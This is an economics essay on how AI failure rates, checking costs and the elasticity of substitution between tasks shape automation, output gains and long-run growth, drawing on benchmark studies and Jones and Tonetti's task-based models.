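A 95 per cent success rate can leave people with different work depending on how the failures are spread. AI may always succeed at 95 tasks in 100 and always fail at the other five, or it may fail at every task one time in twenty.

In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The MIT data cannot show whether a model fails a given task every time or only sometimes, because the five answers to each example came from five different models.

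This weakens one conclusion that Mertens and colleagues draw from the flat curve, that individual workers are less likely to be taken by surprise. Suppose AI goes from always failing at a task to always succeeding within a few months, but in a different year for each task. The average success rate then rises gradually, even though every worker whose job centres on one task sees a sudden change.

The two patterns affect the demand for labour differently. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims and AI handles 950 of them correctly. If the 50 failures are all handwritten claims, staff can process those and ignore the rest. If the failures are scattered at random, someone has to check all 1,000. If checking a claim takes a fifth as long as processing it, checking them all and redoing the failures takes as much work as processing 250 claims. Cutting the failure rate from 5 to 1 per cent reduces this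 only to 210, because the checking alone takes as much work as processing 200.

Human labour on a task disappears when checking the AI's work costs more than it saves. Suppose an insurer spends $20 to process a claim by hand, $4 to check one processed by AI, and $220 to correct an error nobody caught. Checking then saves money only if AI fails on more than 2 per cent of claims. If each uncaught error costs a hundred times as much, checking saves money until the failure rate falls to about one in 5,500. At the pace of improvement in the MIT study, AI would take about twelve years to get from a failure rate of 2 per cent to one in 5,500.

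The task models count a task as automated only when it needs no human labour. By that definition, scattered failures can keep the automated share of tasks at zero while the success rate climbs from 60 to 98 per cent. The share can then jump, because many tasks may become reliable enough at about the same time. In fields where mistakes have very serious consequences, as with driverless cars, automation can be delayed for a long time even as success rates gradually rise.

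AI could take over some of the checking. It can already check programs by running tests, but judging a design or a video is much harder. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and tuned it on older models. When it graded GPT-5.5's work, it accepted 17.9 per cent of the projects, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent. At least 65 per cent of the projects it accepted would therefore have reached the client below professional standard.

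GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations, has a similar but smaller problem. Its automated grader agrees with human experts less often than they agree with each other, by about five percentage points. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

### Reliability on easy questions

The best measurements of occasional failure come from questions that most people can answer in about a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 such questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, put each question to each of 18 models six times. They estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, at least once in four tries, on all four tries,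 and on all four tries at every question in a family.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | Whole family, all four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on one try but averaged only 86 per cent on whole families, because passing a family takes sixteen correct answers in a row. Small failure rates also compound in work with many dependent steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time and nobody corrects the errors, the whole job succeeds 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time.

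On average across the 18 models, questions that a model got wrong all six times accounted for about half the shortfall on whole families, and questions that it got right only sometimes accounted for the rest. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the first three columns are almost identical. It either solves a question every time or never does, so asking again hardly helps. Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, gains fifteen points from three extra tries. As models improve, they may therefore stop making most of their occasional failures first, leaving a small group of questions that they always fail.

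Kelly and colleagues found that employers mostly could not tell in advance which questions a model would fail. Each family has four questions that test the same skill, but a model that fails one is only slightly more likely to fail the other three. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but the models had very little trouble with the other three. Even when a model fails the same question every time, the failure can look random to the user, who still has to check everything.

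About 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More computation per answer does little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its whole-family score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 points on vision. The same paper cites AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, so the last tasks AI learns to do need not be the ones people find hardest.

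These failure rates are higher than most users would see on simple questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. The models also had no tools, such as code execution. People make mistakes too. Individual human testers were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the 136 questions used to build the families, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four testers solved. Employers already use reviews, second signatures and insurance to cope with workers' mistakes.

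AI can therefore work without supervision if its errors are rare or cheap enough, and the best models do better than people on a single try. But people and models tend to fail at different things. In the exam, people were least accurate in mathematics and reasoning and most accurate in vision, while the order was reversed for the models. A human checker is therefore well placed to catch many of the errors that AI still makes, which gives employers a reason to keep one.

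### Work that the tests leave out

None of these tests covers physical work. The MIT researchers excluded 37 per cent of O*NET tasks from their study because a language model would save too little time on them, and many of those tasks are mainly physical. Their highest success rate was 69 per cent, for installation, maintenance and repair, but this covers only the parts of those jobs that a written answer can complete.

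The tests also supply most of the context. METR compares AI with a new employee or an outside contractor who doesn't know the project. Someone who does know it could often finish a two-hour METR task much faster, so an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can replace a day of an experienced employee's work. In the MIT study, every example had to contain all the information needed for an answer, whereas an office worker may spend much of the day finding out which file is current, what a customer really wants or why an earlier attempt failed.

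Mertens and colleagues also excluded work that depends on repeated exchanges with other people and could not fit into a single description. According to Understanding AI, real tasks are often connected to other tasks, and it may not be clear what needs doing. METR found that AI did worse on the messier tasks in its tests, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

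METR's November update partly filled this gap by adding more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train AI by rewarding correct results, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard when nobody can say for months whether a decision was right. If that is the main obstacle, the tail consists largely of work that is slow or difficult to judge, and an S-curve fitted to coding tasks would place the end of the tail too early.

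Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving AI models some of its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

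## How much can output rise while some tasks stay human?

As long as AI fails at some tasks, people have to do them, and that limits how much the economy can produce. How tight the limit is depends on how much of total spending goes to the tasks AI does well, and on how easily those tasks make up for the others. Jones and Tonetti combine the two in one formula. If tasks with a cost share of s become unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

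(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a train journey takes three hours, one of them on a slow stretch of track. If the train crossed that stretch instantly, the journey would take two hours, and the train could make 1.5 times as many journeys in the same time. The number of journeys is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), where s is the slow stretch's share of the travel time. When σ is 0.5, the same formula applies to output, with s as a share of cost instead of time.

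For other values of σ, the derivation starts from the constant-elasticity production function for two groups of tasks:

Y^(−k) = a·U^(−k) + b·R^(−k), with k = (1 − σ)/σ

Y is total output, U is the output of the tasks that are about to become unlimited, R is the output of the rest, and a and b are fixed weights. Because σ is below 1, k is positive, so each term on the right shrinks as the output of its tasks rises. In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum equals the share of spending that goes to its tasks. The first term is therefore s·Y^(−k), and the second is (1 − s)·Y^(−k).

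Now let U grow without limit. The first term falls to zero, and the second stays the same because R has not changed. The new level of output, Y′, must satisfy

Y′^(−k) = (1 − s)·Y^(−k)

Raising both sides to the power −1/k gives Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(1/k), and 1/k equals σ/(1 − σ).

The gain is zero when σ is zero and grows without limit as σ approaches 1. When s is small, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ), so at σ = 0.5 unlimited output of a task adds about as much to GDP as the economy now spends on that task.

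The formula leaves out extra workers or machines for the remaining tasks, automation of further tasks, and faster research. It therefore gives a one-time rise in the level of output, even if that rise takes years to arrive.

### Unlimited software and unlimited thinking

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, and then to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third.

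| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The software figures are small because software is a small part of the economy. But the 2 per cent covers only the tasks that software does now. If better software could also do an accountant's work, s would have to include firms' spending on accountants as well. The software example therefore shows the value of more and better software for its present uses, but is a poor guide to the value of AI that can program. The cognitive example is a better guide to the value of AI that takes over office work in general.

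The one-third share is a guess. If cognitive work made up half of GDP, the gain would be 35 per cent at σ = 0.3, and output would double at σ = 0.5. Spread over ten years, a gain of 19 per cent would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the usual growth of American income per person. A gain of 50 per cent would add about 4 points a year, and in both cases the extra growth would stop after the ten years.

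These figures also assume that displaced cognitive workers produce nothing. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, while the machines used for other tasks stayed the same, the gain would rise from 19 to 48 per cent at σ = 0.3, and from 50 to 100 per cent at σ = 0.5. This assumption is optimistic, since it requires former lawyers and analysts to be as good at nursing or wiring as the people who already do it. Even so, at low values of σ, displaced workers' new jobs can add more to output than unlimited cognitive work by AI.

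### Automating 95 per cent of tasks

The effect is much stronger when few tasks remain. Suppose people do every task in an economy, and all tasks are equally important and use the same amount of labour. Machines then take over 95 per cent of the tasks and do them without limit. Those tasks made up 95 per cent of costs, so 1/(1 − s) is 20 and output is multiplied by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)). Output therefore rises by a factor of 3.6 at σ = 0.3, 20 at σ = 0.5 and 400 at σ = 2/3.

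Those multiples, like the figures in the table above, apply only if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the remaining 5 per cent of tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 times as much labour. Machines have removed every other limit on output, so output rises by a further factor of 20. The next table gives the multiples for this case and for one in which 10 per cent of tasks stay human.

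| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, displaced workers idle | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |
| 10%, displaced workers move | 27 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5%, displaced workers idle | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |
| 5%, displaced workers move | 72 | 400 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, halving the tail from 10 to 5 per cent of tasks raises output by about a third if displaced workers stay idle, and 2.7-fold if they move to the remaining tasks. With a tail of 5 per cent, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 makes output more than five times as large, and moving displaced workers to the remaining tasks makes it twenty times as large. Predictions of output therefore depend more on σ and where displaced workers go than on whether the tail is 5 or 10 per cent. The size of the tail would matter just as much if it were uncertain by a factor of ten, which the evidence on AI's failures doesn't rule out.

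This can make a large difference even if only some workers move. In the example, 95 per cent of the workforce loses its old tasks. If one displaced worker in ten can do the remaining work, the labour available for it nearly triples. If half of them can, it rises more than tenfold. Any barrier to entering the remaining occupations, such as long training, licensing or a lack of physical strength, therefore directly reduces output and also affects wages.

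The factor of 20 also depends on the assumption that machines are unlimited. When machines take over a task in an ordinary economy, workers concentrate on fewer tasks, but the existing machines have to cover more. Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026 describe the first effect as strengthening links and the second as weakening them. When a machine first becomes as cheap as a worker, the two effects cancel out, so switching saves nothing. The full benefit of moving workers comes only after machines are so productive that spreading them over more tasks no longer matters.

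The multiples in the table greatly overstate what AI could add from today, because they start from an economy without machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in 2023 machines did 81 per cent of tasks and received 42 per cent of income. Starting from those figures, if machines became unlimited in the tasks they already do but took over no new ones, output would rise by only 26 per cent at σ = 0.3. If machines also took over more tasks, leaving humans with 5 per cent instead of 19, output would be 2.2 times today's level if the displaced workers stayed idle and 8.5 times if they all moved to the remaining human tasks. At σ = 0.5, the last two multiples would be 6.6 and 25.

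Most of the gain in this calculation comes from machines taking over new tasks and people moving to the remaining ones, and very little comes from machines getting better at tasks they already do. One weakness is that the calculation relies on the 81 per cent figure, which comes from a chatbot's judgement. It also assumes that people are equally productive in all the tasks they still do.

Extra labour can also achieve only so much in some of the tasks likely to stay human. If twenty times as many people looked after patients with dementia at night, every patient could have a carer, and care would be much better. A kindergarten class with twenty teachers seems less likely to be worth twenty times as much as a class with one. Long before staffing rose that much, many people would probably prefer to work less. Measured output would then rise by less than the formula implies, although people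 might be just as well off.

### How low is the elasticity?

The answer depends heavily on σ, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously economists take weak links. National statistics don't record output task by task, so economists usually estimate a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. It measures how much firms increase their use of machines relative to workers when wages rise relative to the cost of machines.

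Jones and Tonetti cite three sources for σ. Gechert and colleagues reviewed many earlier studies in 2022 and argued for an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval estimated values between 0.5 and 0.7 in 2021, and Young estimated about 0.4 to 0.5 for American industries in 2025. All of these are below 1, but in the example with 95 per cent automation and idle displaced workers, output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and more than a thousandfold at σ = 0.7.

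The elasticity between tasks, σ, should be lower than these estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which also include the effect of machines taking over tasks from people. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and clinics respond by using 4 per cent more machinery per worker. The measured elasticity between capital and labour is then 0.4. But some of the extra machinery may be doing tasks that people used to do, such as measuring blood pressure. Only the rest reflects a change in the mix of tasks, such as more scans per consultation. If each accounts for half of the response, σ is about 0.2. Even if a clinic always needed exactly one scan per consultation, so that σ was zero, its elasticity between capital and labour would be positive if it could hand some tasks over to machines.

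Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates as an upper bound. They lowered their main value from 0.5 in their January slides to 0.3 by March. With that change alone, the gain from unlimited cognitive work falls from 50 to 19 per cent. The March value is reasonable because it equals the lowest of the three estimates, but Oberfield and Raval's results would be compatible with a value twice as high.

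Such an upper bound also applies only to the conditions in which economists measured it. Past changes in wages and machine prices were modest compared with the unlimited output in these examples, and the estimates are averages over all kinds of work. The formula uses the same σ whether the last human tasks are unusually hard to do without or are luxuries that customers would readily give up.

### Substitution over longer periods

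Substitution is probably easier over decades than over a year or two. A firm with too few skilled workers can redesign its product, and its customers can gradually switch to something else, as most buyers of hand-made pottery did when it became expensive. Estimates based on short-run changes would miss much of this adjustment.

Some of this adjustment isn't substitution between tasks. If builders switch to prefabricated walls with the wiring already inside, they need fewer electricians on site. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this is a new procedure for the same task, and it counts as automation if a factory machine installs the wiring. An economist who saw only a fall in spending on electricians couldn't tell whether σ was high or machines had taken over the task. The difference matters because a high σ would ease every later bottleneck, while a new procedure removes only one.

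Replacing workers with AI can also become harder over time. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues model AI that analyses images. Training or adapting a system is a fixed cost for each task, so AI has its greatest advantage in tasks that a firm does on a large scale. In their projection, AI of this kind reaches firms with 60 per cent of American employment by 2035, while the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1. A likely reason is that AI first competes with people for many tasks, so a small fall in its price shifts a lot of work. Later, most of the tasks that are easy to switch have already gone to AI. Estimates from the early years of AI could therefore exaggerate how easily it will replace the remaining labour.

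### What computers and past growth suggest about σ

Computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since 2000. This is more direct evidence, because the price of computing has dropped so much. The figures come from a 2024 data release, so they don't include most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

The decline in computers' share of income is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show that σ is as low as 0.3. Suppose the price of computing fell by 15 per cent a year relative to other prices between 2000 and 2023, and computers took over no new tasks. Their share would have dropped from 4.3 to about 0.3 per cent with σ = 0.3, and to about 0.7 per cent with σ = 0.5. The actual drop, to 3.0 per cent, would require a σ of about 0.9. New uses for computers surely kept the share up, and in Jones and Tonetti's model they must have made up nearly all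 of the difference. How much they contributed is unknown, so the decline is compatible with a wide range of values for σ.

Past growth offers some evidence that σ is below 1. On standard measures, the productivity of American business capital fell by about 1 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, even though machines improved. Young first documented this decline in detail, and Jones and Tonetti attribute it to automation. As machines take over more tasks, there is less capital for each one, which lowers measured productivity if σ is below 1 but would raise it if σ were above 1. The decline could also have other causes, such as firms putting capital to worse use, so it supports their explanation without proving it.

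Jones and Tonetti find that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, which provides a further test of σ. The higher σ is, the more growth this automation should have produced by concentrating workers on fewer tasks, and the less is left for other sources of growth. The growth left for improvements in people's abilities and all other progress is −0.1 per cent a year at σ = 0.3, −0.9 per cent at 0.5 and −4.3 per cent at 0.75. The last figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that everything apart from machines got worse by more than 4 per cent a year for seven decades.

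This argument for a low σ depends on the chatbot's estimate of automation. If the true rate was half that estimate, σ = 0.5 would leave a plausible 0.7 per cent a year for other improvements. Overall, the evidence makes a σ of 1 or more unlikely and values from 0.2 to 0.5 reasonable. Across that range, the gain from unlimited cognitive work varies from 11 to 50 per cent if displaced workers stay idle.

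Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post critical of Jones, attributes the slow growth in his model almost entirely to the low elasticity rather than to the rate of automation. The post disputes how much weak links will hold growth back, and suggests that the disagreement comes from different beliefs about how general AI's abilities will be. The formula supports the view that generality matters, because for any σ above zero the gain grows without limit as s approaches 100 per cent. A low elasticity therefore holds output down only while machines cannot do some essential tasks.

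### Losses when an automated task fails

A low elasticity limits the gain from improving a task, but it also makes failures more damaging. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from Jones and Tonetti's work. Output rises by less than 1 per cent if tasks worth 1 per cent of GDP become ten times as productive, but it immediately falls by 68 per cent if they become a tenth as productive.

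The production function gives a fall of 68 per cent if σ is 0.2 and 39 per cent if σ is 0.3. Bayesian Investor also gives 0.2 as Jones's value, so Jones and Tonetti appear to have lowered σ again since March. The next table shows how the asymmetry depends on σ. Its last column assumes that workers and machines can move freely to the failing tasks.

| σ | Tasks become ten times as productive | Tasks become a tenth as productive, immediate effect | The same failure after workers and machines move |
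|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.3% | −68% | −6% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | −39% | −5% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | −8% | −4% |

The losses are so large because a task's share of costs reflects the task's value when it is plentiful. Airlines spend very little on calculating an aircraft's weight distribution, but they can't fly without this calculation. Neely describes how an automated system for these calculations failed at Delta just before Thanksgiving 2026. Crews had to use manual workarounds, and more than 1,000 flights were late.

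The last column shows that if people and equipment can quickly take over the failing task, the loss is much smaller, at only 6 per cent even with a σ of 0.2. Neely argues that staff tend to lose this ability when automation works well, because they forget how to do the task by hand. The immediate losses are also extreme cases in which the task fails across the whole economy at once. When a system fails at just one airline, passengers can often fly with another.

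Still, this asymmetry means that tasks that run on a few shared systems must be very reliable. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold improvement in such a task adds 0.4 per cent to output, while a tenfold decline removes 39 per cent. If nobody can step in, about four days of such failure a year cancel the entire gain. At σ = 0.2, little more than one day does. An economy with strong weak links therefore has good reason to keep trained people available for some tasks even after machines do them better on an ordinary day.

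Jones extended the argument to dangerous uses of AI in May 2026, saying that weak links delay the large benefits while harms can come quickly. Large gains in output require improvements to nearly all the essential tasks, whereas an attacker can do great damage at once by disabling one essential system. In June 2026 Jones went on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, according to an author's note in a Chinese translation of his essay.

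## Do the last tasks hold back growth for decades?

Being able to do one set of tasks in unlimited amounts raises output only once. Growth stays high only if machines keep taking over more tasks, and past inventions never raised growth for long in this way. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and many of them also automated parts of research, but none changed the long-run growth rate.

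Jones makes this point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). The journal's managing editor summarises the essay in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) and takes the view stated in that title. In slides from 1 May 2026, Jones says that AI may be the latest in a line of great inventions that were each needed just to keep growth at 2 per cent, or it may break that pattern because it could automate most of the work of finding new ideas.

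The model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* allows for both outcomes. Its numbers have changed with each version, and the newest is version 0.5, from May 2026. The figures below come from version 0.4, from 29 March, unless marked with another date. All three 2026 versions predate Jones's move to Anthropic in June.

### How ideas and automation feed each other

In the model, the economy makes its output from a fixed list of complementary tasks, with σ at 0.3. It spends a fixed share of that output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas. If the stock grows by 1 per cent, machines become 4.1 per cent more productive at every task they can do, while people become only 0.5 per cent more productive. Machines then become cheaper than people at more tasks, workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, and output rises. Research spending rises with output and produces more ideas.

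Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. In their model, research uses the same output as everything else, so automation anywhere in the economy also helps research. This simplification favors a large effect from AI, because it rules out a laboratory step that holds up research while the rest of the economy grows quickly.

The model also has forces that slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find, so research spending has to grow by 3 per cent a year just to keep the stock of ideas growing by 1 per cent. Tasks also get harder to automate. Jones and Tonetti rank them from easiest to hardest for machines. Among the hardest tasks, the productivity of machines relative to people is proportional to (1 − i)^µ, where i is the share of tasks that are easier and µ is about 3.9.

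With that value, machines have to become about fifteen times as cost-effective, relative to people, to halve the share of tasks that people still do. The Pareto tail is thick, so each tenfold improvement removes only about 44 per cent of the remaining tasks. The assumption comes from fitting the curve to past automation and capital's share of income, so it describes already automated tasks better than the remaining ones.

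At the start of the simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital per worker grows by about 2 per cent a year, which makes labour more expensive relative to machines at the same rate. Together, these raise the cost-effectiveness of machines by about 5.6 per cent a year. Dividing by µ gives an automation rate of 1.4 per cent, close to the average of 1.7 per cent that Jones and Tonetti estimate for 1950 to 2023.

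### From the automation rate to growth

The automation rate leads to a simple rule for growth. Suppose people do a share h of all tasks and are equally good at each of them. There are L workers, and each can produce an amount ψ of any task, so every human task gets ψL/h. In competitive markets, the share of income that goes to labour is

s = h × (ψL/(hY))^(−k), with k = (1 − σ)/σ

Solving for output per worker gives

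Y/L = ψ × s^(σ/(1 − σ)) × (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

If labour's share s stays constant, the middle term adds nothing to growth. With no other source of growth, what remains is

growth = improvement in human productivity + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the automation rate, the speed at which h shrinks. When σ is 0.3, each 1 per cent fall in the share of human tasks raises output per worker by about 1.43 per cent. A full point of this comes from having more labour for each remaining task, and the other 0.43 from having fewer weak links.

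The table assumes that people get 0.5 per cent better at their tasks each year, as in the simulations.

| Automation rate | Time for the remaining tasks to halve | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 years | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 4% | 17 years | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| 6.7% | 10 years | 10% | 14% |
| 13.7% | 5 years | 20% | 28% |

At σ = 0.3, the historical automation rate gives growth of nearly 3 per cent, which is more than the United States has had. Jones and Tonetti attribute the difference to everything else that affects productivity, which together reduces growth by 0.6 per cent a year, possibly because firms have used labour and capital less efficiently. For growth to reach 10 per cent, the number of remaining tasks would have to halve about every ten years, four times as fast as in the past.

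The rule does not include the size of the tail. An economy in which people do 20 per cent of tasks grows at 10 per cent a year if that share shrinks by 6.7 per cent a year, but one in which people do only 2 per cent of tasks grows at less than 3 per cent a year if the share shrinks by 1.7 per cent a year. Growth can therefore be fast even with a long tail, provided that machines keep taking over its tasks quickly.

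The rule holds only if the division of income between labour and capital is stable. If labour's share is falling, growth is lower than the rule predicts. When σ is 0.3, the gap is 0.43 percentage points for every 1 per cent a year that the share falls. The rule also stops applying once machines do everything, because no human share is left to shrink.

A historical calculation supports the emphasis on automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but no more tasks had been automated. At least 87 per cent of growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more capital and labour do not explain, would have disappeared by 2023. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the other two-thirds would have limited output.

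### Three endings

The curve fitted to past automation says little about the very last tasks, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

| What happens to human tasks | Capital's share of income in the end | Growth in the end |
|---|---|---|
| They disappear by a definite date | 100% | Explosive |
| Their share shrinks towards zero but never vanishes | About 36% | 19% a year or explosive |
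| 3 per cent of tasks stay human for ever | 0% | 0.5% a year |

In the first ending, wages eventually rise so high that machines are cheaper at every task. Output then depends only on machines, which can build more and better machines, so growth keeps speeding up. "Explosive" means that income in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date. A real economy would run into limits that the model leaves out. Conversable Economist points out, for example, that AI will not create more land or natural resources.

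In the last row of the table, automated tasks become so cheap that almost all income goes to people, which is the limiting case of Baumol's cost disease.

The middle case is the baseline. There is always some task that machines can't do, but they eventually take over any particular task short of the very last one. Growth can become very fast even though people never run out of work. The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation, which differs between the two simulations.

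### Two speeds of improvement

The slower simulation assumes that AI continues historical patterns, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 2 per cent in 2020. By 2060 income per person is about 2.5 times its 2020 level, which is 13 per cent higher than the 2.2 times it would have reached at constant growth.

Jones and Tonetti put growth at 2.5 per cent by 2075. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the income figure. A gain of 13 per cent in forty years means that growth averaged 0.3 points above its starting rate, and if it had risen steadily, it would already be about 2.6 per cent in 2060. Either way, growth would accelerate too slowly for most people to notice within a working life.

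The faster simulation assumes that AI breaks with the past, and that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

These dates assume that the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry in 2020, which did not happen. They are more useful as waiting times, with growth taking about twenty years to reach 10 per cent and exploding within forty. If the change began at the end of 2026, growth on the same path would reach 10 per cent in about 2046 and explode before 2067.

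Revisions have changed the slower simulation less than the faster one. In the slower simulation, income in 2060 was 19 per cent above trend in Jones and Tonetti's January version and 13 per cent above it in their March version. Jones's May slides show a slightly faster path than in March, with growth eventually passing 3 per cent, rather than 2.9 per cent at the last date marked. In the faster simulation, labelled "Moore's Law everywhere" in the slides, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 instead of just under 10.

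Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of them. The range is very wide, with growth in 2040 barely above 2 per cent in one simulation and five times that rate in the other. Even if the effects start slowly, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Why the endings look alike for decades

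In the slower simulation, the three endings produce almost the same path for 75 years because firms automate the easier tasks first. Whether machines will ever be able to do the last 3 per cent of tasks does not affect an employer's decision about automating a task of medium difficulty.

With the model's parameters, the influence is weak. In the ending in which 3 per cent of tasks stay human, machines' productivity at the next task to be automated is less than 0.1 per cent below the baseline when machines do 81 per cent of tasks, as in 2023. The difference is still only about 1 per cent when they do 90 per cent of tasks. It grows to 13 per cent when they do 95 per cent, and automation stops at 97 per cent.

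The length of the wait depends on the automation rate. If the human share shrinks by 1.7 per cent a year from 19 per cent in 2023, it takes 79 years to reach 5 per cent, when the endings begin to differ noticeably. At 4 per cent a year, it takes 33 years. In this model, growth over the next few decades is therefore slowed by the many tasks that machines will eventually do but have not yet reached, not by the tasks that stay human permanently.

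This also means that economic data up to 2023 fit all three endings equally well and cannot show which one is coming. Jones and Tonetti choose the 3 per cent only to illustrate the possibilities. Two economists who agree about the speed of automation should make nearly the same forecast for 2050, even if one is certain that some jobs will always need people and the other is certain that none will.

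### How strong is the feedback?

Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in one number, Φ. If output rises by 1 per cent and research spending rises with it, the stock of ideas eventually grows by only a third of 1 per cent, because ideas get harder to find. Φ is the percentage by which those extra ideas raise output per person once automation and investment have responded.

If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the one before, and growth settles at a steady rate. If Φ is above 1, each round is stronger, and growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the slower simulation and 2.06 in the faster one.

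The distant future in the slower simulation is very uncertain because its Φ of 0.95 is so close to the dividing line. Long-run growth per person is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. The model sets n at 1 per cent a year, which gives growth per person of 19 per cent a year. That would fall to 9 per cent if Φ were 0.90, and to zero if the population stopped growing.

Small changes can also push Φ past the threshold for explosive growth. In January the same historical calibration had feedback strong enough for an explosion, and Jones and Tonetti said in a February talk that it would come after a 75-year delay. The March version lists µ as 3.46, but its values for Φ and for capital's share match 3.93, which it lists for a neighbouring parameter, so the two numbers have probably been swapped. If 3.46 were correct, Φ would be about 1.1 and growth would eventually explode. These changes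 to Φ have little effect on the next few decades, because the economy starts so far from its long-run path.

The feedback loop between output and research does not by itself explain the early acceleration in the slower simulation. At the start, output grows by about 3 per cent a year, 2 per cent from output per person and 1 per cent from population growth. Research spending therefore also grows by 3 per cent, which is just enough to keep ideas growing at 1 per cent. On its own, the loop would keep growth in output per person near 2 per cent, as expected in a model fitted to a long period of steady growth.

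The drag of 0.6 per cent a year disturbs the balance, because Jones and Tonetti assume it will slowly fade to zero. With ideas still growing at 1 per cent, removing the drag raises long-run growth in the equations from about 1.9 to 2.9 per cent. This increase is as large as the whole acceleration in the first several decades of the simulation. The 13 per cent gain by 2060 depends heavily on an assumption about the rest of the economy, so it is a poor measure of what AI adds. The faster simulation does not have this problem, because its feedback is strong enough to raise growth even if the drag never fades.

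Both simulations also rely on the weak automation estimates that came from ChatGPT. If the true historical rate was half the estimate, the calculated lead of machines over people in the whole economy falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Past growth would then have come mostly from other sources, and there would be little historical evidence for a flywheel.

### What faster forecasts require

The growth rule can be used to judge more dramatic forecasts. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan 2026) describes three scenarios for the American economy that Anthropic published in September 2026. In the most extreme, AI does almost all knowledge work on its own, and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. With σ at 0.3, the rule implies that the remaining human tasks would have to halve about every seven years, or faster if labour's share of income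 were falling. Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, which would require a halving every three to four years.

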